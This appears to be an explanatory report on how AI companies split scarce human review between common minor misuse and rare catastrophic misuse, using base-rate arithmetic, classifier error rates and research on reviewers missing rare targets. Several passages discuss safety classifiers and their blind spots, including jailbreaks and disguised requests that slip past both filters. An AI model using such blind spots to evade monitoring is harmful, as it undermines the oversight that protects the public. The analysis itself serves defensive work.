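# Allocating scarce human review between frequent minor misuse and rare catastrophic misuse of AI

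## What do human reviewers at an AI company do, and what limits their time?

Companies that run AI chatbots forbid uses such as fraud, harassment, weapons development and the sexual exploitation of children, and they search their own traffic for violations. Software does almost all of the searching, because no workforce could read everything users type. OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). In human review, a trained person reads a conversation or account that the software has flagged and decides what to do about it. Far more cases deserve review than reviewers have time to read, so every company has to choose, by plan or by default, which ones a person reads.

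The stakes differ enormously between cases. Minor misuse, such as phishing emails, spam and fake reviews, is frequent and does limited harm per case, though the total harm may be large. Catastrophic misuse is rare but could contribute to mass casualties or comparable damage. The usual example is someone who uses a chatbot to work towards a biological weapon. Few such attempts are known. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that hundreds of users had asked about biological weapons or poisons since summer 2025, though some were presumably curious rather than dangerous.

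Much of what reviewers see falls between minor and catastrophic misuse. A man who threatens his former workplace could kill several people, which is far worse than spam and far short of an epidemic. Computer intrusion covers the whole range, from a teenager guessing passwords to the campaign that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, disrupted in 2025. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that suspected state-sponsored attackers in that campaign used Anthropic's coding tool to attempt break-ins at roughly thirty organizations. Child sexual abuse material also fits these categories badly, because it turns up every day and no case of it is minor.

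### From alert to decision

A classifier is a model that scores content for a particular kind of violation. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the classifier blocks the content or raises an alert, which marks a conversation, request or account as possibly breaking the rules. OpenAI's statement *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes what happens next.

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT over several evenings about the opening hours of a former employer's office, then about its guards, then about buying a rifle. No single message breaks a rule, but OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become apparent only over a long conversation or across several conversations. Its detection tools include classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before they answer), blocklists, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known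 illegal images. If one of these tools flags the account, a reviewer trained on OpenAI's policies reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it, and any pattern in the user's behavior over time, because software can detect a signal without correctly identifying the user's intent.

If the user turns out to be writing a thriller, the reviewer dismisses the alert or moves it down the queue. If the user has broken a rule, the company can choose from a range of penalties. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings, limits on sharing, and restricted or terminated access, and says the choice depends on legal requirements, the severity of the violation and the user's record. Software handles much of the milder enforcement. In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and warns users that they may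 lose access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) similarly says the company may warn users it merely suspects of a violation, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI aims to immediately ban users who seek help with violence, and may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

If the reviewer sees signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate the case in more detail and assess the overall risk against structured criteria. OpenAI does this for only a limited subset of cases, and mental-health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones. When a conversation points to an imminent and credible danger to other people, the company refers the case to the police. The user in the example need not have specified a target, a method and a date. Most enforcement, including most bans for violence, involves only OpenAI and the user. If a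 banned user appeals, someone has to review the case again. A single alert can therefore lead to three reviews, the last of them months after the first.

Anthropic uses a model to screen conversations before human review. Zhang and colleagues describe a method in which Claude receives a short instruction after each of its answers to assess the conversation. It reports whether the request was potentially harmful, the type of harm, and whether it refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated high priority, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Because these figures compare Claude's judgments with another model's, they measure agreement between the two more than accuracy. On a service of this size, flagging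 1% of harmless conversations still produces a great many alerts.

### How much enforcement there is

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the previous six months, it had banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The jump is recent, since Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, according to its *Platform Security* (2025).

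Appeals grew in proportion to bans, at roughly 3.5 for every hundred, but overturned bans rose from about 3% of appeals in late 2025 to about 11% in early 2026. The most likely explanation is that faster enforcement banned more people who had done nothing wrong. However, a more lenient appeals process would produce the same numbers, and some of the reversals may come from appeals filed in the earlier period.

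The 11.4 million total combines bans for very different reasons, so it can't be read as a count of dangerous users. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its Usage Policy, which covers fraud and scams as well as weapons, but also for breaking its consumer or commercial terms or its rules on which countries it serves. Someone who signs up from an unsupported country counts the same as someone who asks for help with a nerve agent, and the company does not break the total down. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports, from the filing Anthropic made before selling shares to the public, that customers whose use violated company rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue on that scale suggests that far more of these customers were ordinary paying users who broke a rule than people planning mass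 murder.

People cannot have studied each of the 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned in half a year, unless the company employs reviewers on a scale it has never mentioned. At five minutes per account and 30 hours of actual reading per person per week, the work would take about 1,200 full-time reviewers. Software probably decides most of these bans alone. OpenAI gives no total for bans on its transparency page, but in its 2024 report it described a more manual process, in which trained staff typically identify the individual violations that can lead to a user losing an account.

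The number of human reviewers at AI companies is hard to establish. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, requires companies to report on their content moderation, and OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists human moderation resources among the things to disclose. But there is no headcount in that letter, in OpenAI's narrative report for 2024, or in the overview in Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). For 2025, both companies put their detailed data in separate spreadsheets. The reports cover only the parts of each service that fall under the act, so even a precise number would not describe the whole review staff.

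The act has stricter rules for the very largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 42 makes them report their moderators for each official EU language, and DFRLab used these reports to compare six social media companies in *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, ChatGPT's search function alone had about 185.6 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2026. In April, when the latest published figure was 120.4 million, Williams and Meijer (2026) reported in *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* that the European Commission was still assessing whether to apply the stricter rules.

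### Work that a company cannot put off

The law requires some of a company's work, so the company can't postpone it the way it might leave phishing alerts until tomorrow to read biology alerts today. US law requires an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that reviews the reports and passes them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for January to June 2026, up from 75,027 a year earlier. These figures count reports rather than offenders, since the company may file several reports about one user or one image and sends supplements in the most serious cases.

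Reports of abuse material take up reviewers' hours. In 2024, OpenAI temporarily removed an image when its classifiers flagged it as possible abuse material, had a human moderator look at it, and reported it only if the moderator judged it illegal. If the company still works that way, moderators look at much of the material behind its roughly 700 reports a day, as well as the flagged images that turn out to be legal.

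Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the same half-year. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and these leave reviewers little to decide because the image is already known. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for material not yet in any database, and 193 concerned matters such as grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. For these two smaller groups, a reviewer probably has to examine the material closely or read a whole conversation before the company can say what it has found. Reporting grew from the previous half-year, but the exact increase is uncertain because Anthropic gave the earlier figure as 5,005 pieces of content, not as a number of reports.

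Appeals also commit reviewers' time in advance. OpenAI said in its 2024 report that a human agent reviews them. The DSA gives users of the services it covers a right to complain about moderation decisions, and it bars companies from settling those complaints by automated means alone. Anthropic does not say whether a person handles every appeal. If people reviewed all 398,000 of its appeals at five minutes each, the work would occupy about 40 full-time reviewers, not counting time spent on new alerts. Appeals usually contest decisions about ordinary violations, so this time goes mostly to minor misuse and to people wrongly accused of it.

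The act also requires companies to accept notices of illegal content from users and from "trusted flaggers", organizations that regulators have approved to submit them. In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's EU reporting form to report 20 ChatGPT answers about self-harm and eating disorders. They received one reply within two weeks, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test used one account and covered only two weeks, harmful advice is not always illegal, and OpenAI may have read reports it did not answer. Still, so few replies are what one would expect if staff spend little time on these reports.

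Government requests for user data are fewer but growing quickly. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests, up from 224, 75 and 10 in the previous half-year. Lawyers presumably deal with most of them, but an emergency request needs someone who can quickly read and understand what is in an account.

Conversations about suicide also take up reviewers' time, though they are not misuse. OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's. Parents cannot read the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says they may get a notification when the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. In April 2026 the company said it would soon let adults, too, name a trusted contact to receive such notices. It has not said whether a separate team from the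 abuse reviewers checks these cases. Either way, the work requires people with similar training. It is also more urgent than most abuse review, because a suicide alert that waits until Monday may be useless, whereas the same delay on a fraud alert costs some money.

### Why hiring does not remove the limit

Cox reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations under the internal name Project Lily. They rate and criticize the chatbot's answers so that the company can improve them. Although this work has nothing to do with catching abusers, it shows that OpenAI has money to pay people to read conversations. Why not hire a few thousand abuse reviewers to read everything that raises an alert?

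Reviewers' time is scarce partly because the company sets the length of their queue when it chooses the score at which a classifier raises an alert. Lowering that score brings in more real cases, along with many more harmless ones. A company that doubles its staff has good reason to lower the score, which fills the new hours. For very rare harms, reviewers spend most of those hours on innocent people, because nearly all alerts about such harms are false. Usage also grows. Anthropic's appeals rose more than sevenfold in half a year, and it would be hard to recruit and train reviewers at that pace.

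New reviewers also need supervision. At OpenAI, internal experts regularly check reviewers' decisions and retrain them when they make mistakes, and human raters test whether the classifiers are still accurate. Both tasks take experienced people away from reviewing cases, and supervision takes more time with every hire. Language adds to the difficulty, since recognizing a veiled threat in Estonian requires a reviewer who knows the language well or a translation that preserves the tone.

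Each additional reviewer means another stranger reading users' private conversations. The Project Lily contractors see no usernames, and OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal information. But Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, points out that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, sometimes including where the person may live, and that OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that the filter makes mistakes. Constantin also cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that a company must tell people who will receive their data before sharing it, even if the recipient couldn't identify them. Abuse review is more intrusive than answer rating because a reviewer who has to judge intent needs the user's history, other conversations and sometimes the identity that a filter would remove. OpenAI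 says it limits its abuse reviewers' access to user information and has them work within secure systems, but those precautions become harder to enforce as the number of reviewers rises.

The tightest limit is on expertise. General reviewers decide whether a conversation breaks a written policy, which a company can teach a capable person to do. Alerts about biology are harder to review. The reviewer has to judge whether an answer about growing a microbe brought the user closer to a weapon than a textbook would have, or whether the user is just a student preparing for an exam. The field calls that extra help uplift, and judging it takes laboratory training. Few people have this training, and they cost more and have other work they could do. Threat investigators are scarce for a different reason. They connect accounts, work out who is behind them and follow a group as it changes its methods,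 and a case like the intrusion campaign against thirty organizations can occupy a team that would otherwise have cleared hundreds of simple alerts.

Investigators also spend time on misuse that is not catastrophic. In 2024, OpenAI illustrated its proactive investigations with a search for users who wanted to defraud or scam others. That is a sensible use of skilled people, but it leaves fewer of them for other work. A company cannot simply train its general reviewers to the level of its biologists, because it would have to teach a large and changing workforce what a working weapons protocol looks like, which is knowledge it is trying to keep from spreading.

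## Why are most alerts about a very rare harm false?

How far a company can trust a classifier's alerts depends on the classifier's precision, which is the share of its alerts that are real. Three numbers determine precision. The base rate is the share of all cases that involve the harm the company is looking for. Recall is the share of those cases that raise an alert, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one.

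Take N conversations with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f. There are N × b real cases, and N × b × r of them raise an alert. There are N × (1 − b) harmless conversations, and N × (1 − b) × f of those raise an alert too. Precision is the real alerts divided by all alerts, and N cancels out:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause given the evidence. When b is tiny, 1 − b is almost 1 and false alerts outnumber real ones, so precision is roughly b × r / f. If one harm is a thousand times rarer than another, the precision of its alerts will be about a thousand times lower, unless the false positive rate is lower too.

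### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 10 are real attempts at catastrophic misuse and 1 million are minor misuse. Both base rates are assumptions chosen for simple arithmetic. Ten a day may well be too high, since the Wall Street Journal's count for ChatGPT was only hundreds of users in more than a year. The company runs a separate classifier for each kind of misuse, each with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate.

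| | Catastrophic misuse | Minor misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases per day (assumed) | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Real alerts | 9.5 | 950,000 |
| False alerts | about 100,000 | 99,000 |
| Precision | about 1 in 10,500 | about 91% |
| Reviewers needed, at ten minutes an alert | about 2,100 | about 21,900 |

The two classifiers are equally good and raise almost the same number of false alerts. Their precision differs because one queue also contains 950,000 real alerts, while the other contains fewer than ten.

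Reading the whole catastrophic queue would take about 16,700 hours a day, or about 2,100 people working eight-hour days. Each would review 48 alerts a day and see a real attempt about once every 220 working days, or roughly once a year, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.99% of the time.

The queue of minor misuse alerts is ten times longer, but people don't have to read most of it. About 91% of its alerts are correct, so software can warn every flagged user and leave the mistakes to appeals. Catastrophic alerts need human review more, because if software banned users or called the police based on an alert alone, it would act against more than ten thousand innocent people for each guilty one.

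An alert with a 1 in 10,500 chance of being real still carries a lot of information, because the conversation had only a 1 in 10 million chance of being an attempt before the alert. The increase is 950-fold for both classifiers, which is recall divided by the false positive rate (0.95 / 0.001). Whether a 1 in 10,500 chance justifies ten minutes of an expert's time depends on how bad the harm would be.

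### Why the false positive rate matters more than recall

Catching more of the real cases of catastrophic misuse barely improves the precision of a company's alerts. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would only increase precision from 1 in 10,500 to 1 in 10,000. Halving the false positive rate would double precision. For half of the alerts to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in ten million.

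Stefan Axelsson brought this argument into computer security with *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He argued that false alarms were the factor that limited intrusion detection systems, which search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. Until then, researchers had mostly worried about whether these systems caught enough attacks. The base-rate fallacy is people's habit of ignoring how rare something is when they judge what a positive result means. Axelsson illustrated it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

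Axelsson's journal paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a small office network with a few tens of workstations and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The network writes a million log records a day. Axelsson assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are evidence of an attack. Even if the system detects all of these records, its false alarm rate has to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. Detecting just 70% of them at that false alarm rate lowers the share of real alarms only to about 58%. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real even with perfect detection.

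Axelsson assumed a base rate 200 times higher than the one assumed here for catastrophic misuse, so the chatbot company has a much harder problem. Axelsson also doubted that the problem would ease over time, because faster computers produce more records while attacks are unlikely to increase as fast. The same is probably true of chatbots, since growing use for homework and coding adds many harmless conversations but few would-be poisoners.

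Axelsson also expected frequent false alarms to make security officers ignore alarms, even when they had time to check each one. No one had yet run experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Burglars had long exploited this by tampering with alarm systems during working hours, when guards were used to false alarms.

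The same arithmetic makes overall accuracy a poor measure of a classifier for rare harms. The classifier in the worked example raises 100,000 false alerts and labels 99.9% of conversations correctly, whereas one that never raised an alert would label 99.99999% correctly.

### How low published false positive rates are

Anthropic has published error rates for classifiers meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers block answers as the model writes them, so a false positive denies a user an answer but does not necessarily take up a reviewer's time. Their error rates still show what is technically achievable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original system, in which one classifier screened the user's input and another screened the model's output. The system refused more than 95%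 of jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that were not used in training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

The successor wrongly blocks far fewer queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new system flagged 0.05% of queries in live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. This includes any real attempts, but these are so rare that the figure is nearly the same as the false positive rate.

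The new design accounts for only part of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design for comparison, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the improvement seems to come from better training and calibration, or from differences in the traffic. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but they needed far more compute and testers broke them more often.

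In the worked example, a 0.38% false positive rate would produce 380,000 false alerts a day alongside the 9.5 real ones, so about 1 alert in 40,000 would be real. At 0.05%, there would be 50,000 false alerts a day, and about 1 alert in 5,300 would be real. The company would need about 1,000 reviewers to read every alert at that lower rate. Users would meet far fewer wrongful refusals than at 0.38%, but reviewers would still get thousands of false alerts for every real one.

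### Adding a second filter

A company can have a slower, more careful classifier check the first classifier's alerts before people see them. Suppose this second classifier passes 90% of the real alerts and 0.1% of the false ones. About 100 of the 100,000 false alerts remain, along with about 8.6 of the 9.5 real ones. Precision rises from 1 in 10,500 to nearly 8%, and two or three reviewers can read all the remaining alerts. But recall falls, and the company now misses about 1.4 of the ten real attempts each day instead of 0.5.

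Cunningham and colleagues used two stages mainly to save computing power. The first stage is a probe, a classifier that uses very little computing power because it works from numbers the chatbot already computes while it answers. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which scored the exchange with a separate language model and combined the two scores. Only 0.05% of traffic was flagged in the end, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what reached it. A false positive at the first stage leads only to another check, so the company can set that stage to pass on exchanges even when the evidence of misuse is weak.

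The 8% figure assumes that the second filter clears the first one's false alerts as well as it would clear ordinary conversations, which it probably doesn't. The first filter has already removed the recipes, holiday plans and spreadsheets, leaving material such as microbiology coursework, thrillers about plagues and worried parents' questions about household poisons. It flagged these conversations because they resemble catastrophic misuse, and the second filter may well flag them for the same reason. A second filter that made exactly the same mistakes as the first would remove none of them. Even one that flagged only 10% of them would leave 10,000 false alerts, reducing precision to about 1 in 1,200, and the company would need about 200 reviewers instead of three.

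A second filter therefore helps most when its mistakes have different causes from the first's. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by combining classifiers in pairs, with each pair set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Two language models that both read the text caught only modestly more attacks together than either did alone. A language model combined with the probe did much better, and their scores were less closely correlated. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people who were trying to break the system, so it mainly shows that the two methods miss different attacks. It is less certain that they also clear each other's false alerts, and the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language models did. Information from outside the conversation, such as what else the account has been used for, might reduce the overlap in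 mistakes more than another model reading the same words would.

### Judging accounts over time

A company can also combine evidence from an account's conversations before it calls in a reviewer. Suppose a new user has two conversations and both raise alerts. If the alerts were independent, each would multiply the odds by 950, and a prior chance of 1 in 10 million would become odds of about 1 to 11, as good as the second filter achieves in its ideal form. Combining evidence can also improve recall for plans that no single conversation reveals.

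Alerts from one account are rarely independent. A graduate student whose questions about viral genetics set off the classifier on Monday will probably set it off again on Thursday, and the second alert adds little evidence. Busy accounts also raise more false alerts by chance. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless user with 500 conversations a year has a 39% chance of raising at least one alert and a 9% chance of raising two or more, even if false alerts occur independently. Two alerts are therefore much weaker evidence of misuse when they come from 500 conversations than when they come from two.

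The same problem arises when a company combines many weak signals about a person. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that tracks 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. The average innocent person matches five indicators, and about 226 in every million match 15 or more. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, a rule that flags anyone with at least 15 matches would flag tens of thousands of innocent accounts. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is only about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>, but the rule accepts any 15 of the 1,000, and the number of possible combinations is enormous.

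Pollanen also shows that such rules flag some groups far more often than others. If one group matches each indicator twice as often as everyone else, about 8% of its members reach 15 matches, about 370 times the usual rate. For a biological weapons alert, that group would be working biologists, who have innocent reasons to match many indicators at once. A sensible system would compare a virologist's account with those of other virologists, but the company would need to know that the user is a virologist.

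Waiting for more evidence also delays the response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a study of the same problem in network security, notes that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. A week's delay does little harm when the suspect is a spammer, but someone assembling a weapon may already have what they need by the time a second or third alert arrives, and a careful one can open a new account for each question.

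### What a better classifier saves

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that looks for new images of child sexual abuse, which hash matching can't find. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated from user-uploaded images that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones.

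Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 were abusive, for a precision of 10%. If the new one flags 520 and still finds the same 100, its precision is about 19%. Whatever the starting precision, finding the same number of real cases with 52% as many flags multiplies it by 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. This fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

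If nearly half of the old tool's flags could disappear without losing any abusive images, nearly half of them must have been false, and possibly many more. Moderators who look at every flag would have about half as many to check. This saving is much smaller than an ideal second filter would give, but OpenAI estimated it from real uploads.

Early users of the classifier report very different results. According to Newsroom America, reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures measure different things, since fal's covers only the highest-scoring flags and invideo AI's may depend on the company's own rules for bans. The two services may also have very different base rates of abuse, and a classifier with identical settings will be more precise where abuse is more common.

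For the same reason, a classifier's precision on a test set is a poor guide to its precision in use. A test set needs many abusive images to measure recall. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 99% if half of the test images are abusive, but below 1% on a service where one image in 10,000 is. The classifier's model card (OpenAI, 2026), which describes its training, tests and limits, explains this gap. ROOST, an organization that makes free safety software, calls it the kind of information companies need to set thresholds and plan how many reviewers to employ, in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

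Recall can also mislead, because an average hides which cases the classifier misses. Using the same model card, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed abuse of Black children two and a half to four times as often. A classifier for weapons requests could have similar gaps despite high average recall, for instance in a language that was scarce in its training data.

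### Estimating what the classifier missed

Reviewers can calculate precision by counting how many of the alerts they read were real. Recall is harder to calculate because the missed cases are among the conversations that raised no alert and nobody read. Fraud investigators have the same problem with transactions they never examine.

The standard remedy is to have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations. This works well for minor misuse. In the worked example, the classifier misses 50,000 cases a day among about 99 million unflagged conversations, or roughly 5 in every 10,000. If reviewers read 10,000 and find five, the company can estimate that the classifier misses about 50,000 a day and has a recall of about 95%. With so few finds, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, though a larger sample would narrow that range.

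Reviewers who sample unflagged conversations for catastrophic misuse will almost certainly find none, but this proves much less than it seems to. If a share p of the unflagged conversations are missed cases, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, or about e<sup>−np</sup>. That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3. So after finding none in n conversations, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of missed cases is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

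If reviewers read 10,000 conversations and find no missed attempts, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3 in 10,000. In a day's traffic of 100 million conversations, that allows for up to 30,000 missed attempts, though the example assumes only ten attempts in total. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10 million would require reading 30 million conversations, which at ten minutes each would occupy the team of 2,100 for about 300 days. Even then, the company would have shown only that the classifier misses no more than about ten attempts a day, which would be true even if it caught none. Confirming 95% recall would require reading about 600 million conversations, or six days of the service's entire traffic, without finding a miss. The reviewers would also have to make almost no mistakes, since a single careless judgment could outweigh the rate they were trying to measure.

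Other ways to search for missed cases take less reviewer time, but each misses some. Reviewers can read more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold, where missed cases should be most common, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This doesn't help find requests disguised well enough to score as low as harmless ones. A stronger model can read millions of conversations in place of people, but it will miss requests whose disguise works on both models.

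The remaining option is to test the classifier with attacks that the company has collected or commissioned. The 95% that Sharma and colleagues reported comes from such a test, and it is a valid measure of recall against the methods in the test set. It could not cover methods that nobody had yet thought to try, and recall matters most against a person who has invented one. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff later tested that generation of classifiers further and found two classes of attack that could get past it.

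## How reliably do people and AI models spot the rare real case?

In the worked example, a reviewer on the catastrophic queue has to recognize a real attempt about once a year, after dismissing some 10,000 harmless alerts. Psychologists have found, mostly in experiments with pictures, that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They call this the low-prevalence effect.

### How rarity changes what people see

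Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues made the low prevalence effect widely known with an experiment in 2005. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated X-rays of luggage, and the researchers varied how many pictures contained a tool. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that Wolfe's volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

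If abuse reviewers' misses rose in the same way, the company would lose more real cases to its reviewers than to its classifier. In the worked example, reviewers would dismiss about 2.9 of the 9.5 real alerts a day instead of 0.7, while the classifier misses 0.5 real cases a day.

Other researchers have since found the effect with letters, road hazards, baggage images, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that trained radiologists and US airport screeners show it too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but rarity can't explain all of those misses, since tumors can be faint and smugglers hide their weapons.

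The best summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). It pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison set a condition with 1–30% targets against one with 40–60%. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", with a standardized difference of 1.8 (psychologists usually call 0.8 large). Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with enough data to include.

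Signal detection theory explains how people can miss more targets without getting worse at telling them apart. Suppose each case gives the reader an impression of danger, which is stronger on average for real cases, and the reader reports every case whose impression exceeds some threshold. The reader's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average real case and the average harmless one, in standard deviations:

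d′ = z(share of real cases reported) − z(share of harmless cases reported)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A reader who reports 93% of real cases and 7% of harmless ones has a d′ of 1.48 + 1.48, or about 2.95. If the same reader raises the threshold for reporting until he or she misses 30% of real cases, d′ stays at 2.95 and the reader reports only about 0.8% of harmless cases. For 1,000 cases, 10 of them real, the two thresholds compare as follows.

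| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases missed | 0.7 | 3 |
| Harmless cases reported | 69 | 8 |
| All mistakes | 70 | 11 |

The higher threshold is sensible for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, but it is a bad choice for a company that would rather recheck sixty harmless conversations than miss two attempts at a biological weapon. Since the reader can still tell the cases apart, the company could ask for a suspicion rating instead of a yes or no and decide for itself how high a rating justifies a second look.

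Ratings would not help with material the reviewer never took in. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory in which people have a second threshold, for how long they search before giving up. A reviewer who gives up early on a 200-message conversation has only skimmed it. Attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This is somewhat at odds with the meta-analysis, because lapses of attention should also reduce sensitivity. Both causes probably contribute, in proportions that depend on how tedious the task is.

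### What researchers have tried as a remedy

Wolfe's group tested seven changes to the search task, including having people search in pairs, forcing them to answer more slowly, and mixing frequent targets in with the rare ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that helped people find more rare targets was an occasional burst of trials with many targets and feedback on each answer. The bursts also produced more false alarms. In the worked example, if reviewers wrongly escalated 3% of the 100,000 daily false alerts instead of 1%, specialists would receive 2,000 more cases a day.

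The failure of pairs is discouraging, since a second reader is the obvious safeguard. Two people who both expect to find nothing are likely to dismiss the same case. If their mistakes were independent, two readers who each miss 30% of real cases would together miss 9%. Wolfe's pairs worked together, so readers who work separately might do better, though the company would pay for twice the reading.

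Incentives help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but how often a target appeared still influenced them more than its reward. False feedback can also help. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers falsely told volunteers that they had missed targets, and the volunteers then found more of the real ones. In a simulated mammography task, exaggerated reports of misses made people call too many scans abnormal instead of too few. An employer could hardly keep using this method, because it requires lying to staff about their mistakes.

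Inserting test cases is an honest alternative. Suppose the company adds two invented attempts to the 48 alerts each reviewer reads in a day. It would need about 90 reviewers on top of the 2,100, and attempts, real or invented, would make up about 4% of the queue instead of 1 in 10,500. People still miss many targets at 4%. But each reviewer would see about 440 test cases a year, so the company could estimate that person's miss rate reasonably well, which it can't do from real attempts because they are far too rare.

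The estimate's accuracy would depend on how closely the invented cases resemble real ones. Staff can write only the kinds of attempt they have thought of, and experienced reviewers may learn to recognize invented cases by their style.

Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Summaries after a block of trials had no such effect, although all six estimates came from a single publication. A company that runs tests would therefore do better to tell reviewers promptly about the attempts they missed than to confirm each correct dismissal.

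### Does this apply to reading conversations?

Participants in the meta-analysis's experiments searched medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes or letters, and none read chat logs. But the higher threshold seems to come from what people expect to find, which should affect someone reading chat logs much as it affects someone looking at an X-ray. The effect also appears in tasks that are closer to judgment than to search, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same stranger.

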